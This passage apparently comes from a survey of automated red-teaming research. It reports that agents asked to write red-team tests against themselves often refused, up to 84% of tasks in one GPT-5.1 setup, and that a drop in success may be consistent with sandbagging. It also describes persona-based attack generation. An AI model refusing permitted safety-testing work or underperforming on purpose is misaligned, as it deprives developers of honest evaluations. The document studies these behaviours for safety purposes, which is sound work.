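The tested agent made the diagnosis in both arrangements, but the red team's success rate was 17 points lower when that agent also wrote the next test than when a separate session wrote it. One reason is that the tested agent often refused. Refusals affected 47.8% of tasks when it wrote the tests and 13.9% when a separate session did. In one of the two GPT-5.1 setups, the refusal rate rose from almost zero to 84.0%.

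In the other GPT-5.1 setup, the agent refused on only 3.6% of tasks, yet success with malicious users still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, but they don't claim to know the model's intent. The separate session had a record of earlier attempts and could concentrate on finding a better test, while the tested agent's context was mostly about the task it had just done. That difference may explain the drop without sandbagging, so the separate session's advantage doesn't show that it had better judgement.

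In a smaller study with GPT-5.5, self-diagnosis combined with a separate test writer again beat the alternatives, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. Only this top arrangement kept its rank throughout, although the paper reports that the order of all three stayed the same. In three of the four comparisons, an agent that did both jobs exposed more failures than two separate sessions did, the reverse of the main result. How much is lost by letting an agent write its own tests therefore seems to depend on the model.

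### Personas and the variety of tests

A red team also needs varied tests, and developers sometimes use personas to get them. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite a set of test requests from the point of view of an expert, such as a political strategist, or an ordinary user, such as a yoga instructor. In some runs the persona stayed fixed, and in others the model generated new ones to suit each request. GPT-4o was also the model being tested, and it judged whether its own answers were unsafe. A follow-up with the same main title (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to test six models.

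In the next table, success is the share of tests that produced an unsafe answer. The variety score is higher when the tests have fewer words in common. Each range covers the two fixed personas of that kind.

| Persona | Success, GPT-4o | Variety, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Variety, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Fixed expert | 18–28% | 0.49–0.51 | 21–26% | 0.55–0.58 |
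| Fixed user | 13% | 0.54–0.60 | 13–14% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Generated users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

A fixed expert persona exposed more failures but made the tests more alike, since every test reflected the same character. Generated expert personas exposed nearly as many failures as the better fixed expert without reducing variety. Generated user personas produced the most varied tests but exposed only slightly more failures than using no persona.

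The variety score is weak evidence that the tests exposed different faults. Tests written by a yoga instructor persona and a political strategist persona could use different words but reveal the same weakness. Measuring the variety of failures would require sorting the unsafe answers by cause. The experiments also don't show that a persona makes criticism more accurate, because the personas wrote tests but never diagnosed the results.

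The follow-up also had 11 professional AI testers write their own personas. All of them said the resulting tests went in directions they would not have thought of. Participants were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when the persona was written in the first person than when it described someone else. One said that writing "I" felt too close.
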